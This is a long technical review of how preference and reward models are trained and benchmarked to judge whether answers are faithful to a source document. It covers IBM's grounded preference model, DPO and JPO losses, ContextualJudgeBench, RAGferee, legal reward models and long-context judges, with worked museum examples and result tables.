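Each item in a pair is a triplet of a document, a conversation that ends with the user's question, and a response. The winning and losing triplets can differ in any of the three parts. Suppose a science museum's web page lists a closing time of five o'clock and a ticket price of $12, and an art museum's page lists a closing time of six.

Most of the pairs, about 1.8 million, came from six entailment datasets. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Naseem's team paired examples that had the same premise or the same hypothesis but different labels, and made the supported example the winner. If the shared premise is the science museum's page, "The museum closes at five" beats "The museum closes at six". If the shared hypothesis is "The museum closes at five", the science museum's page beats the art museum's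 page. The entailment data was created by people, but they did not rank answers.

FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, supplied 522,181 pairs, and VitaminC, which tests claims against contrasting evidence, supplied 318,302. The published table also lists 708,581 pairs from SciTail and 51,485 from SNLI, but these two figures may be swapped, because SNLI is much larger than SciTail.

Entailment examples contain no user question, so a model cannot learn from them whether a supported statement answers what the user asked. To teach this, the team took documents with several questions and correct answers, and swapped the questions. "The museum closes at five" is the preferred answer to "When does the museum close?" and a rejected answer to "How much is a ticket?", although the document supports it in both cases.

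In the model-gap recipe, language models of different strengths answer the same question about the same document, and the stronger model's answer is labelled as preferred. The models, from strongest to weakest, are Falcon-180B, Falcon-40B and three sizes of Flan-T5. If Falcon-180B writes "A ticket costs $12" and the smallest Flan-T5 writes "$12", the longer answer is preferred because Falcon-180B wrote it. The recipe does not check whether the preferred answer is faithful to the document.

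The last recipe starts with an answer known to be faithful. Two Flan-T5 models generate more answers to the same question at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words, and therefore mistakes, more common. Three automatic faithfulness metrics, ANLI, FactCC and SummaC, are used to score these answers, and any that score below a threshold become losers paired with the faithful answer. For example, "The museum closes at five" might be the winner and "The museum closes at nine on Sundays" the loser.

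| Recipe | What differs within a pair | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment pairs | The document or the response | Labels in existing datasets |
| Question swap | The conversation | The question the answer was written for |
| Model gap | The response | The ranking of the models that wrote the answers |
| Filtered samples | The response | Faithfulness metrics |

When a pair changes only the document or the question, the response is identical on both sides, so its length, style and confidence give no clue to the winner. A model that ignored the source would give "five" the same score with either museum's page. But answers from Falcon-180B and a small Flan-T5 may differ in style, and a preference model can then learn to pick the winner by style, without using the document.

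In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about models that answer questions about images. If the rejected image differs from the original in overall style, a model can tell them apart without checking the detail that matters. They therefore edited one detail of each image and kept the rest as similar as possible.

### From triplet to score

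The IBM model is a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder with 435 million parameters. An encoder can use the words before and after each word to represent it, whereas a language model such as Mistral uses only the words before. The model takes the document, conversation and response as one input, with a marker on each token showing whether it belongs to the response. A final linear layer converts the encoder's summary of the whole text into a single score, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the scores of the winning and losing triplets.

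The team trained five variants. One used only the entailment pairs, three added one kind of synthetic pair each, and one used all of the pairs. Each variant trained for 100,000 steps in batches of 20, or about 2 million pairs. The mix had ten entailment pairs for every synthetic pair of a given kind, so a variant with one kind of synthetic data was trained on roughly 180,000 synthetic pairs. The team trained each variant once and did not tune the training settings.

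### Comparing scores across documents

Pairs that join two different documents can make scores comparable between prompts, which an ordinary preference model's scores are not. Suppose that a model has seen only pairs within each museum's page and has learned these scores:

| Response | Science museum's page | Art museum's page |
|---|---|---|
| "It closes at five" | 2 | 5 |
| "It closes at six" | 1 | 6 |

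The model ranks the responses correctly for both museums, with a loss of 0.31 each time. But the wrong answer for the art museum scores 5, while the right answer for the science museum scores 2. A third pair ranks "It closes at five" higher with the science museum's page than with the art museum's. Its score difference is −3 and its loss is 3.05. Lowering both of the art museum's scores by 4 reduces this loss to 0.31 and leaves the other two losses unchanged. Supported answers then score 2 and unsupported ones 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them for both museums.

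This lets the preference model serve as a faithfulness classifier as well as a reward. But the pairs directly compare only documents that share a claim, so scores for documents that don't share one are comparable only if the model generalises.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that preference models have to generalise anyway. A public chatbot league may collect over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a separate score for each chatbot. In preference training, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the preference model must predict the answer's score from features of the text. Sun, Shen and Ton also found no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt.

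### Why these pairs do not fit standard DPO

In DPO, the score of an answer is its log-ratio to the reference model plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If the prompt $x$ includes the document and the conversation, the score difference between two triplets is

$$r(x_w,y_w) - r(x_l,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x_l)} + \beta \log \frac{Z(x_w)}{Z(x_l)}$$

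When both sides have the same prompt, the last term is zero. When the documents or questions differ, it is generally nonzero, and calculating $Z$ requires too much compute. A separate preference model outputs the score directly, so it doesn't need $Z$.

Suppose the reference model outputs "five" 90% of the time and "six" 10% of the time, whichever museum's page it is given. Supported answers have a true score of 3 and unsupported ones 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy then outputs "five" 99.4% of the time for the science museum and 31% for the art museum. The table compares the true score differences with the log-ratio differences under that policy.

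| Preference | Score difference | Log-ratio difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Five" is better with the science museum's page than with the art museum's | 3 | 1.17 |
| "Six" is better with the art museum's page than with the science museum's | 3 | 4.83 |
| "Five" is better than "six" for the science museum | 3 | 3 |
| "Six" is better than "five" for the art museum | 3 | 3 |

The difference in the top row is too small because an answer that already has a probability of 90% cannot become much more likely. Training on that pair with standard DPO would push the policy past its optimum to make up the missing 1.83, while training on the pair in the next row would pull the policy back.

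The two errors are equal and opposite, so regrouping the triplets can remove them. The bottom two rows use the same four triplets as the top two, but each pair now shares a page, and the log-ratio differences are exact. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies this regrouping to images. Its loss takes two similar images and, for each one, compares the answer that suits it with the answer that suits the other. Deng and colleagues instead put both images in one prompt and tell the model which one to answer about.

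Both teams report better results than with methods that omit the $Z$ term. But both also added other losses and built new training data, so their main comparisons do not isolate the effect of omitting $Z$.

Regrouping is easy for IBM's swapped questions because every question has a correct answer in the dataset. For "How much is a ticket?", "It costs $12" is preferred to "It closes at five", and the pair fits standard DPO. Regrouping is harder for an entailment pair with a shared claim, since the dataset may contain no supported claim for the losing document. IBM's model-gap pairs and filtered samples already share a prompt, so they need no regrouping.

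### Joint Preference Optimization

A ranking objective can also accept different prompts directly. Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), which Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, replaces the probability of the answer with the probability of the prompt and answer together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w, y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w, y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l, y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l, y_l)}\right)\right]$$

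Here $\pi(x,y) = \pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$. If the prompts are the same, the $\pi(x)$ factors cancel and the loss reduces to the DPO loss. If they differ, the DPO derivation still works when applied to the whole text, because all texts then share one normalising constant $Z$.

However, the policy can now reduce the loss by making the winning prompt itself more likely. Suppose the log-ratio of the winning document rises by 3 and nothing else changes. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin grows by 0.3, but the policy has learned nothing about whether the document supports the answer. This could be a serious problem for grounded data, where the document is often much longer than the answer.

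Bansal and colleagues tested JPO on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. They randomly paired answers to different prompts and asked ChatGPT which answer suited its own prompt better. They then trained Mistral-7B on these pairs and an equal number of ordinary ones. With ChatGPT as the judge, JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on the summaries and 3.3 on the dialogue. DPO used only the ordinary pairs, so it had half as much data. With the same number of pairs for both methods, JPO still led by 4.2 points on the summaries.

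Comparing answers to different prompts seems harder for people, at least for summaries. Two human annotators agreed 62% of the time on summaries of different posts and 69% on summaries of the same post. For dialogue, the figures were nearly equal, at 68.8% and 70.1%. But comparisons across prompts also supplied information that same-prompt comparisons lack. When both answers had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one of them 71% of the time.

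JPO can handle different sources, since each Reddit post is the source for its summary. But ChatGPT both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, and its instructions combined accuracy with coherence and harmlessness. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether JPO makes a policy more faithful.

### Training Mistral with the scores

For the PPO stage, the IBM team took 99,901 prompts, but not the answers, from eight datasets of questions and dialogues. Mistral-7B-Instruct was given each question with its document and generated an answer, which the preference model scored against both.

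The KL penalty strength started at 0.05. To fit the training on one 80-gigabyte GPU, the team stored Mistral's weights in 4-bit form and trained small added matrices. A run took 38 hours. Inputs were limited to 900 tokens and answers to 150, so the experiment covers short passages and answers.

GPT-4 then compared the answers of two policies at a time, with access to the document, on 50 questions from each of six datasets. Three of the datasets had also supplied PPO prompts and three were new. The team told GPT-4 to judge correctness and helpfulness, allowed ties, and shuffled the order of the answers.

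The policy trained with the entailment-only model did better than the original Mistral. Adding model-gap pairs produced a policy that beat the entailment-only one by 62% to 23%. Adding all three kinds of synthetic data brought a smaller gain. The model-gap policy also beat policies trained with two other reward models, OA-RM for general helpfulness and WeCheck for faithfulness, by 7 to 9 points.

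Two of the team's examples suggest why a preference model might need to judge both qualities. In the first, a user asked for the water temperature at the mouth of the River Welland, which the document did not give. The policy trained with OA-RM generated the answer "15 degrees Celsius", while the one trained with IBM's model generated a response stating that the document did not provide the temperature. In the second, a user asked how the sperm whale got its name. The WeCheck policy gave the whale's dimensions, while the IBM policy gave the name's origin in spermaceti, a waxy substance. The team acknowledged that their model also sometimes prioritised faithfulness over answering the question, though less than WeCheck did.

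### How far the results can be trusted

The leads over OA-RM and WeCheck are about the size of the sampling error. If one policy wins a share $p$ of $n$ comparisons and the other wins a share $q$, the standard error of the lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p + q - (p-q)^2}{n}}$$

With 300 comparisons and 15% ties, as in the contest between the two IBM variants, an 8-point lead has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true lead could be from −2 to 18 points. An 8-point lead would exceed its margin of error only with about 500 comparisons, or with ties in about half of the 300. IBM's model led both rivals, which is mildly encouraging. The 62% to 23% result is much more reliable, because its 39-point lead is well above the margin of about 10 points.

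These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. PPO results can also vary between runs, and the team trained only one policy, Mistral-7B-Instruct, once with each reward model. GPT-4 had also helped choose the variant compared with OA-RM and WeCheck, and no humans judged the outputs.

OA-RM may not have been a strong baseline either. The *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* card, one developer's page for a smaller model, reports that OA-RM averaged 32.0 on a newer benchmark where guessing scores about 25.

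Automatic metrics raise a more basic doubt about what the 62% to 23% result measured. An appendix to the IBM paper reports scores for the trained policies' answers on the same three faithfulness metrics the team used to filter samples, and on BERT-KPrecision, which measures how closely the answers resemble the document. Higher numbers mean more faithful answers in the first three columns and closer resemblance in the last.

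| Data for the preference model | ANLI | FactCC | SummaC | Resemblance to document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Entailment pairs only | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Entailment plus question swap | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Entailment plus filtered samples | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Entailment plus model gap | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

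The model-gap policy, which GPT-4 ranked highest, scored below the entailment-only policy on all three faithfulness metrics. It scored above the untrained Mistral on two of them but below it on ANLI.

One explanation is that the entailment-only policy copied from the document. Its resemblance score of 0.75 is far above the others, and copied text is easy to mark as supported even when it doesn't answer the question. GPT-4 could then reasonably prefer the model-gap policy because it is more helpful, but this preference wouldn't be evidence that the policy is more faithful. The model-gap policy may also have become less faithful. People could check the answers against the documents to distinguish between these explanations.

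The policy trained with the filtered samples scored lower than the entailment-only policy on ANLI, FactCC and SummaC, the metrics used to select those samples. Only one synthetic pair was added for every ten entailment pairs, so such large drops may partly reflect differences between single PPO runs.

### The preference model as a classifier

The team also tested whether the preference model could recognise unfaithful text, using TRUE, a benchmark of 11 datasets. Performance is the percentage chance that the model scores a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. The two texts usually have different sources, so the model's scores must be comparable across documents.

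| Model | Dialogue | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B trained on ANLI | 77.7 | 81.5 |
| WeCheck | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| IBM, entailment pairs only | 86.4 | 83.1 |
| IBM, entailment plus model gap | 86.7 | 80.7 |
| IBM, all data | 87.2 | 84.3 |

When trained on all its data, the IBM model scored one point higher than WeCheck on dialogue and half a point lower overall. Naseem and colleagues called the dialogue result a new state of the art in 2024. Training on entailment data alone gave most of this performance, and adding the synthetic pairs raised the score by 0.8 points on dialogue and 1.2 overall.

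Adding only model-gap pairs lowered the overall score from 83.1 to 80.7, although GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with them. The team concluded that a model learns more about general preference than about faithfulness from these pairs, and the metrics for the trained policies fit that conclusion. A reward model that is better at classifying faithfulness may therefore not produce the answers a judge likes best.

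The choice of encoder made a larger difference on TRUE than the synthetic data did. Trained on the same pairs, T5-large scored 77.4 overall and GPT-2-large 68.6, both below DeBERTa despite having more parameters. The team suspected that reading in both directions helps, but the three networks were also pre-trained differently. Newer models may not follow the same pattern. According to the developer's card that lists OA-RM's score, the strongest entries on that newer benchmark are language models that read in one direction.

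### An earlier model built from rules

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft Research had already used rules to make preference pairs in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023). Their preference model scores an answer to a question and can also take passages of evidence as input. The smallest version has 220 million parameters.

The team started with answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and preferred those with more upvotes. They added five rules, which they called axioms:

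- An answer to the question beats an answer to a related question.
- ChatGPT's answer with retrieved passages beats its answer without them.
- An accurate answer beats a version with false claims planted in it.
- An answer based on relevant passages beats one based on irrelevant passages.
- A combination of the two most popular answers beats a less popular answer.

The related-question rule and IBM's question swap both target answers that are sensible but don't address the question. Unlike IBM, Rosset's team kept the question and changed the answer, so their pairs fit standard DPO.

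They also used a different loss, $\max(0,\, \lambda - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. This loss is zero once the winner leads by $\lambda$, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The value of $\lambda$ depended on the ratio of votes for upvoted answers and was 0.25 for most pairs written by a language model.

Human annotators checked examples of each kind of pair. The team dropped a kind of pair from training if annotators preferred the intended winner less than 70% of the time. IBM's team did not report checking its synthetic pairs this way.

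On 500 difficult research questions, the 220-million-parameter model agreed with the majority of human annotators 66.8% of the time, compared with 65.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4 called 8.9% of the comparisons ties, which may account for the small difference. A version of the smaller model trained only on upvotes agreed 38.3% of the time, so the rules helped.

Giving the preference model the evidence improved its accuracy in three of four cases. When the small model compared ChatGPT's answers written with and without retrieved passages, access to the passages raised its accuracy from 53.4% to 79.0%. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter version fell slightly, from 74.3% to 72.1%. Both versions improved when comparing answers based on relevant and irrelevant passages, from 92.8% to 98.1% for the small model and from 90.3% to 97.1% for the large one.

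Rosset and colleagues' study shows agreement with human judgements more directly than IBM's does. However, they did not train a policy with their model, so the study gives no evidence about what happens when PPO trains a language model to get high scores.

### Release and later use

The IBM team said it was releasing its model under an open licence. In September 2025, however, the Hugging Face repository for IBM Research's *grounded-preference-model* contained only a configuration file and a 31-byte README, with no weights. IBM had uploaded to it only once, on 4 June 2024. Anyone repeating the experiment from that repository would first have had to rebuild the data and retrain the model.

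Any later use by IBM or replication by others is hard to find. In December 2024, *RAG-RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models in retrieval-augmented generation, still described building a specialised reward model as an open challenge. A year after the IBM paper, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) cited the lack of public datasets and specialised reward models as their reason for building new ones.

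## How well preference models judge an answer against its source

A preference model can have the source in its input and still not use it. To test for this, researchers give the model a source, a question and two answers, and count how often it picks the better answer. Models trained on general preferences do poorly, especially when the right response is to decline to answer. Training on a few thousand pairs with the source in the input raises accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the best general model. Few experiments have used such a model to train a policy.

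### Which answer counts as better

A judge may have to choose between a faithful answer that leaves things out and a complete one that adds an invented detail. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) settles such cases with a fixed order of priorities. The first is whether the model should have answered. If the source contains the answer, a response that gives it beats a refusal; otherwise, the refusal wins. When both responses attempt an answer, the more faithful one wins. Completeness decides between equally faithful answers, and conciseness between equally complete ones.

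The benchmark ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairs of answers, split almost evenly between eight tests. Five tests use question answering and three use summaries, where refusals are rare. In one of the refusal tests, the source does not contain the answer. For example, if a museum's page gives no ticket price, "The page does not list a price" should rank above "A ticket costs $12".

Some pairs come from datasets in which people had already marked the faults in several answers. For others, a language model wrote a faulty answer or introduced a chosen fault into a good one. It made answers less complete by dropping some points and expanding on others, which kept the length about the same, and less concise by inserting quotations from the source.

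### Why chance differs between judges

A judge that reads two answers together may favour whichever comes first. Xu and colleagues therefore ran each pair in both orders and counted the judge as right only if it picked the better answer both times, a measure they call consistent accuracy. A judge that guesses has a 50% chance each time, so it scores 25%, and one that always picks the first answer scores zero. A preference model that scores each answer separately gives the same result in either order, so guessing scores 50%.

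Published tables list preference models alongside models that compare two answers, which makes the preference models look better than they are. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 20 judges and general models in the original study, was right in both orders on 55.3% of pairs and in at least one order on 68.3%. The average of the two, 61.8%, is its accuracy on a single reading, where chance is 50%. By that measure, o1 is slightly ahead of the best general preference model, a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork, which scored 59.7% in tests by Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues in *RAGferee*. OffsetBias, a judge with 8 billion parameters, averages only 52.9%.

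### Where general models go wrong

o1 preferred the answer to a refusal 96.0% of the time when the source contained the answer, but preferred the refusal only 48.4% of the time when it didn't. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter preference model scored 92.8% and 8.0% on the same two tests, close to the 100% and 0% that a model would get by always scoring an answer above a refusal. Coman and colleagues attribute this to training data with few examples of a refusal being the better response. Training a policy to raise this model's score would often reward it for inventing an answer when the source doesn't contain one.

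o1 scored lowest on conciseness, with 15.3% for answers to questions and 27.0% for summaries, compared with 25% for guessing. In the question-answering pairs, the padded answers averaged 281 tokens and the concise ones 116, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Judges also became less accurate as the source and the answers grew longer.

Judges may reach a correct verdict without applying the intended criterion. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. Counting only verdicts reached for the right reason lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average, mainly on completeness and conciseness. This is a rough check, because GPT-4o scored only 45.8% on the benchmark. Telling the judges which criterion to apply helped a little. A majority vote among three judges, or among ten verdicts from one judge, rarely helped.

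Specialised checkers have trouble with refusals too. MiniCheck-7B estimates how likely it is that the source supports a text, and Xu and colleagues compared its estimates for the two responses. It picked the more faithful answer to a question 83.2% of the time and the more faithful summary 70.4% of the time. But when the correct response was a refusal, it picked the refusal only 20.4% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because a refusal makes no claim about the subject that the source could support.

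### Testing whether the source matters

A benchmark can include sources without requiring a model to read them. *RAG-RewardBench* has 1,485 pairs, built from 18 datasets, six search methods and answers by 24 language models. Besides general helpfulness and harmlessness, it covers reasoning across several documents, citing precisely, abstaining when appropriate and handling contradictory documents. Four commercial models rated the answers out of five. The researchers dropped prompts on which the four models' ratings conflicted and formed pairs from answers whose ratings differed by one to two points.

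The best of the 45 models tested was a 70-billion-parameter judge from Skywork, which scored 78.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored lower on citations, at 68.1%. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 scored 55.1% when its own probabilities were used to rate the answers, while a preference model of the same family and size scored 65.3%. Zhou and Li also found that preference models did better than a model's own probabilities in their test of unfamiliar preferences.

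A graduate-level annotator checked the labels by judging 50 pairs from each of the benchmark's six parts. The annotator's judgments correlated with the labels at 0.84 on average, from 0.74 for reasoning across documents to 0.92 for harmlessness. A person would therefore usually pick the same winner, but might be able to do so from the answers alone. When Coman and colleagues removed the sources, the scores of four general preference models fell by only 3 to 5 points. Either these models make little use of sources, or most of the pairs can be judged without them.

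### How RAGferee builds its pairs

Coman and colleagues, at Amazon and the Idiap Research Institute, turned MS MARCO, an existing question-answering dataset, into training pairs. It has about 800,000 search queries, each with ten passages and labels showing which passages help answer the query. They set aside the queries already marked as having no answer, because those would be too easy to decline. To get harder unanswerable queries, they looked for the full document behind each passage in a second collection. If a document needed for the answer was missing, they relabelled the query as unanswerable, although other passages on the same topic often remained. A query with two useful passages could lose one and still be answerable, so some of these labels may be wrong.

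Language models from seven families answered 50,000 queries of varied kinds. DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer for whether it addressed the question, whether the source supported it, and whether it correctly declined to answer. For an answerable query, the preferred answer had to address the question and be supported by the source, while the rejected answer failed at least one of these tests. For an unanswerable query, a response that declined was preferred to one that answered.

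The team also balanced how often each language model's answers won and lost, so that a preference model could not do well by recognising the writer's style, as it could with IBM's model-gap pairs. They produced 5,000 pairs, one in ten with an unanswerable query, and used 4,000 for training. They did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human judgements.

Four models trained on these pairs, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, scored between 70.0% and 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench. The table compares the largest of them with the best general preference model, which Skywork trained on 80,000 pairs. Random guessing would score 50% in every row.

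| Test | Skywork, 27B | RAGferee, 24B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, source has the answer | 88.8% | 92.4% | +3.6 |
| Refusal, source lacks the answer | 23.2% | 81.6% | +58.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 76.8% | 87.2% | +10.4 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 61.2% | 75.6% | +14.4 |
| Completeness, questions | 64.4% | 65.6% | +1.2 |
| Completeness, summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% | −4.4 |
| Conciseness, questions | 43.5% | 76.5% | +33.0 |
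| Conciseness, summaries | 49.6% | 57.0% | +7.4 |
| Average | 59.7% | 75.2% | +15.5 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 15.5-point average gain comes from two tests, refusing when the source lacks the answer and preferring concise answers to questions. The two faithfulness tests together contribute about 3 points. The RAGferee model's error rate in spotting unsupported answers to questions fell from 23% to 13%. It improved much more at recognising when to decline, but got slightly worse at preferring complete summaries.

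RAGferee models trained on only 500 pairs already beat most of the general preference models, and those trained on 1,000 beat all the earlier models. Coman and colleagues also trained versions that name the better answer instead of scoring each one. These reached a consistent accuracy of 46.8% to 53.9%, compared with 22.3% to 42.4% for the same language models without the training.

### The same loss with and without the source

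To find out what the source contributes, Coman and colleagues trained the same four models again without it. The table gives the results on ContextualJudgeBench and on 500 held-out RAGferee pairs.

| Model | ContextualJudgeBench, with source | ContextualJudgeBench, without | RAGferee pairs, with source | RAGferee pairs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 70.0% | 52.3% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
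| Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 74.5% | 54.8% | 81.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 14B | 72.2% | 56.6% | 83.4% | 55.2% |
| Mistral-Small, 24B | 75.2% | 56.9% | 81.8% | 51.4% |

Without the source, every model fell to within 7 points of random guessing. Scores on ContextualJudgeBench dropped by 16 to 20 points, about three times the gap between the weakest and strongest RAGferee models. With 2,000 test pairs, each score has a margin of error of only about 2 points, so chance can't explain the drop.

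Both sets of models were trained on 4,000 pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, so neither the loss nor the amount of data explains the difference. But the team rebuilt the pairs for the second set without using DeepSeek-V3's label for whether the source supported an answer, so unsupported answers could win and answers no longer lost for lack of support. For the first set, the source helped determine the winners and was also part of the models' input. The experiment measures the combined effect of these two uses.

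Training on the original pairs with the source hidden would help separate them. It would probably still give poor results because, as in the earlier museum example, the model would never see the page needed to tell which answer is right. A refusal such as "The page does not list a price" also can't be checked without the page. Even so, the ablation is the clearest evidence that a ranking loss can teach a model to judge faithfulness when the source is present, but teaches it very little about faithfulness otherwise.

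Results on *RAG-RewardBench* complicate this conclusion. With the sources included, the RAGferee models scored between 59.2% and 63.1%, while the four general preference models scored between 67.3% and 74.1%. Removing the sources raised the RAGferee models' scores by 3 to 8 points. Coman and colleagues take this increase as a sign that their models use the sources and that the benchmark's sources are often unhelpful.

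One less favourable explanation is that the models learned to use passages like those in MS MARCO and have trouble with other kinds. Another is that the two benchmarks reward different answers when a source is wrong. The tests of conflicting documents in *RAG-RewardBench* include planted documents with false information, and the true answer is scored as correct. A model trained to reward faithfulness could lose points there by preferring an answer that a false document supports. Scores for each part of the benchmark would help to show how much of the shortfall this explains.

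### Refusals and answer length in law

A lawyer may prefer no answer to one that the retrieved documents don't support. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built pairs for this setting from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They gave each question six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the passage with the answer and nine distractors, and three contained only distractors. They chose the distractors at random, by keyword search or by semantic search.

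Four language models answered every question with every set of passages, producing 2,400 answers. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled whether each answer attempted the question and, if so, whether it was faithful, correct and complete. The winner of each pair was the answer that did better on the first of these qualities where the two differed. If the passages lacked the answer, only declining counted. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 pairs, and set aside 156 of them for testing. When three other models repeated the labelling, 92% of the winners stayed the same and about 1% reversed. No legal experts checked the labels.

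The judges in this study are language models trained with DPO. The standard form can be used because both answers in a pair share a question and a set of passages. The researchers scored each answer by its log-probability instead of DPO's log-ratio, using either the total, which favours short answers, or the average per token.

Before training, 14 open models, including Qwen3.5 models from 2026, scored only slightly above chance on ContextualJudgeBench. Most favoured shorter answers, and they did better on conciseness than on completeness or refusal. The scoring method probably explains much of this preference. It can't fully explain the weak results on refusal, because when the source lacks the answer, the benchmark's refusals and invented answers are almost the same length, averaging 64 and 63 tokens. When Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on pairs from the benchmark, it improved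 most at refusing when it should.

The table shows accuracy on the legal pairs after different kinds of training.

| Training pairs | Gemma 2, 2B | Ministral, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| Legal | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Both | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Legal, with balanced lengths | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| Both, with balanced lengths | 81.4% | 84.9% |

A test set of 156 pairs has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so the differences between the middle rows are uncertain, but the jump from balancing the lengths is clear. In the original legal pairs, refusals were often shorter than the unsupported answers they beat, while complete answers could be longer than the incomplete ones they beat. Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and losing answers to match the length and structure of good answers, but kept the fault in each losing answer. The rewritten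 refusals follow templates, so the models may partly have learned to recognise the templates.

Ministral also improved on questions about housing law in US states, from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions where the answer was yes but only 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the others, which is good evidence that it had started to use the statutes. But Qwen3.5-27B rose only from 50.8% to 53.0%, and neither model's gain on bar exam questions was larger than the margin of error.

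The researchers called their benchmark LegalRewardBench. A separate benchmark of the same name (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more powerful models on 1,331 pairs of answers in Chinese, covering tasks from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 83.7% and GPT-4o 74.6%. The best model trained specifically as a judge or scorer reached 78.3%. In a blind recheck, people agreed with one another on about 79% of pairs, so the top scores may be close to the limit of what the labels can measure.

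These pairs show that outside evidence helps even strong judges, although they don't test faithfulness to retrieved passages. When Huang and colleagues added a reference answer to the input, accuracy rose from 86.9% to 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 80.5% to 88.7% for GPT-5.2. A reference answer is easier to use than a source because it states the conclusion, while a judge given a source must first find the relevant passage.

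### When the source is long

Finding that passage gets harder as the source grows. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with sources of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. The benchmark uses automatic measures, such as overlap with a reference summary, to determine which answers are better.

In a first test, four judges did well when the source had fewer than 1,000 tokens, and one was nearly perfect on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%. Some scores were far below chance, and Llama-3.3-70B got 0% on one task at the longest length. This was partly because the judges stopped giving verdicts in the required format. In other cases, their explanations contradicted their verdicts. But in the main experiments, Qwen2.5-72B scored higher at 128,000 tokens (80.8%) than at 4,000 (61.4%).

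Reliable labels for such long sources are hard to get, so Tang and colleagues picked out the relevant passages and had a strong model judge the answers using only those. They then put the rest of the text back and trained smaller models to reach the same verdicts from the full source. In a second stage, they used a variant of DPO to teach the smaller models to give explanations that matched their verdicts.

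Averaged over all lengths, the training raised Qwen3-8B's score on pairs from 38.4% to 62.1%, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 61.1%. When the benchmark's rankings of up to four answers are also included, its score rose from 31.3% to 43.9%, while Gemini scored 40.9%. Neither model was a reliable judge, because guessing scores 37.5% on the whole benchmark. The training also lowered Qwen3-8B's score on ordinary short comparisons by about 3 points.

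### From judging pairs to training a policy

Tang and colleagues also used one of their trained judges to choose training data. A language model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts with long sources, the judge picked one, and the model then trained on the chosen answers. This improved its results on a set of long-document tasks, whereas training on the original dataset's answers made its results worse. A judge trained only on short inputs was not useful for choosing answers. This suggests that better judgement of long sources can produce better training data, although the tasks measured general performance, not faithfulness.

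The other studies did not do this. Coman and colleagues describe the use of their models in policy training as an open question. Franzone and colleagues used language models as judges. These models could also write legal answers, but the researchers did not test whether DPO had made those answers more faithful.

*RAG-RewardBench* offers some indirect evidence from seven reward models, each of which chose the best of 32 answers to questions that require several documents. The models that were more accurate on the benchmark's pairs of this kind also tended to choose answers that contained more of the reference answer, with an average correlation of 0.80. With only seven models, this estimate is rough. Choosing among 32 answers also exploits a preference model's mistakes much less than training a policy against it does.

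Training against a very accurate preference model can still produce a bad policy. In the earlier example of over-optimisation, the preference model overrated only one rare answer. It would correctly rank 98.9% of pairs of different answers sampled from the reference model. Yet under a weak KL penalty, the optimal policy gave the overrated answer almost every time. A benchmark's fixed pairs are unlikely to include the rare answers that a policy finds during training.

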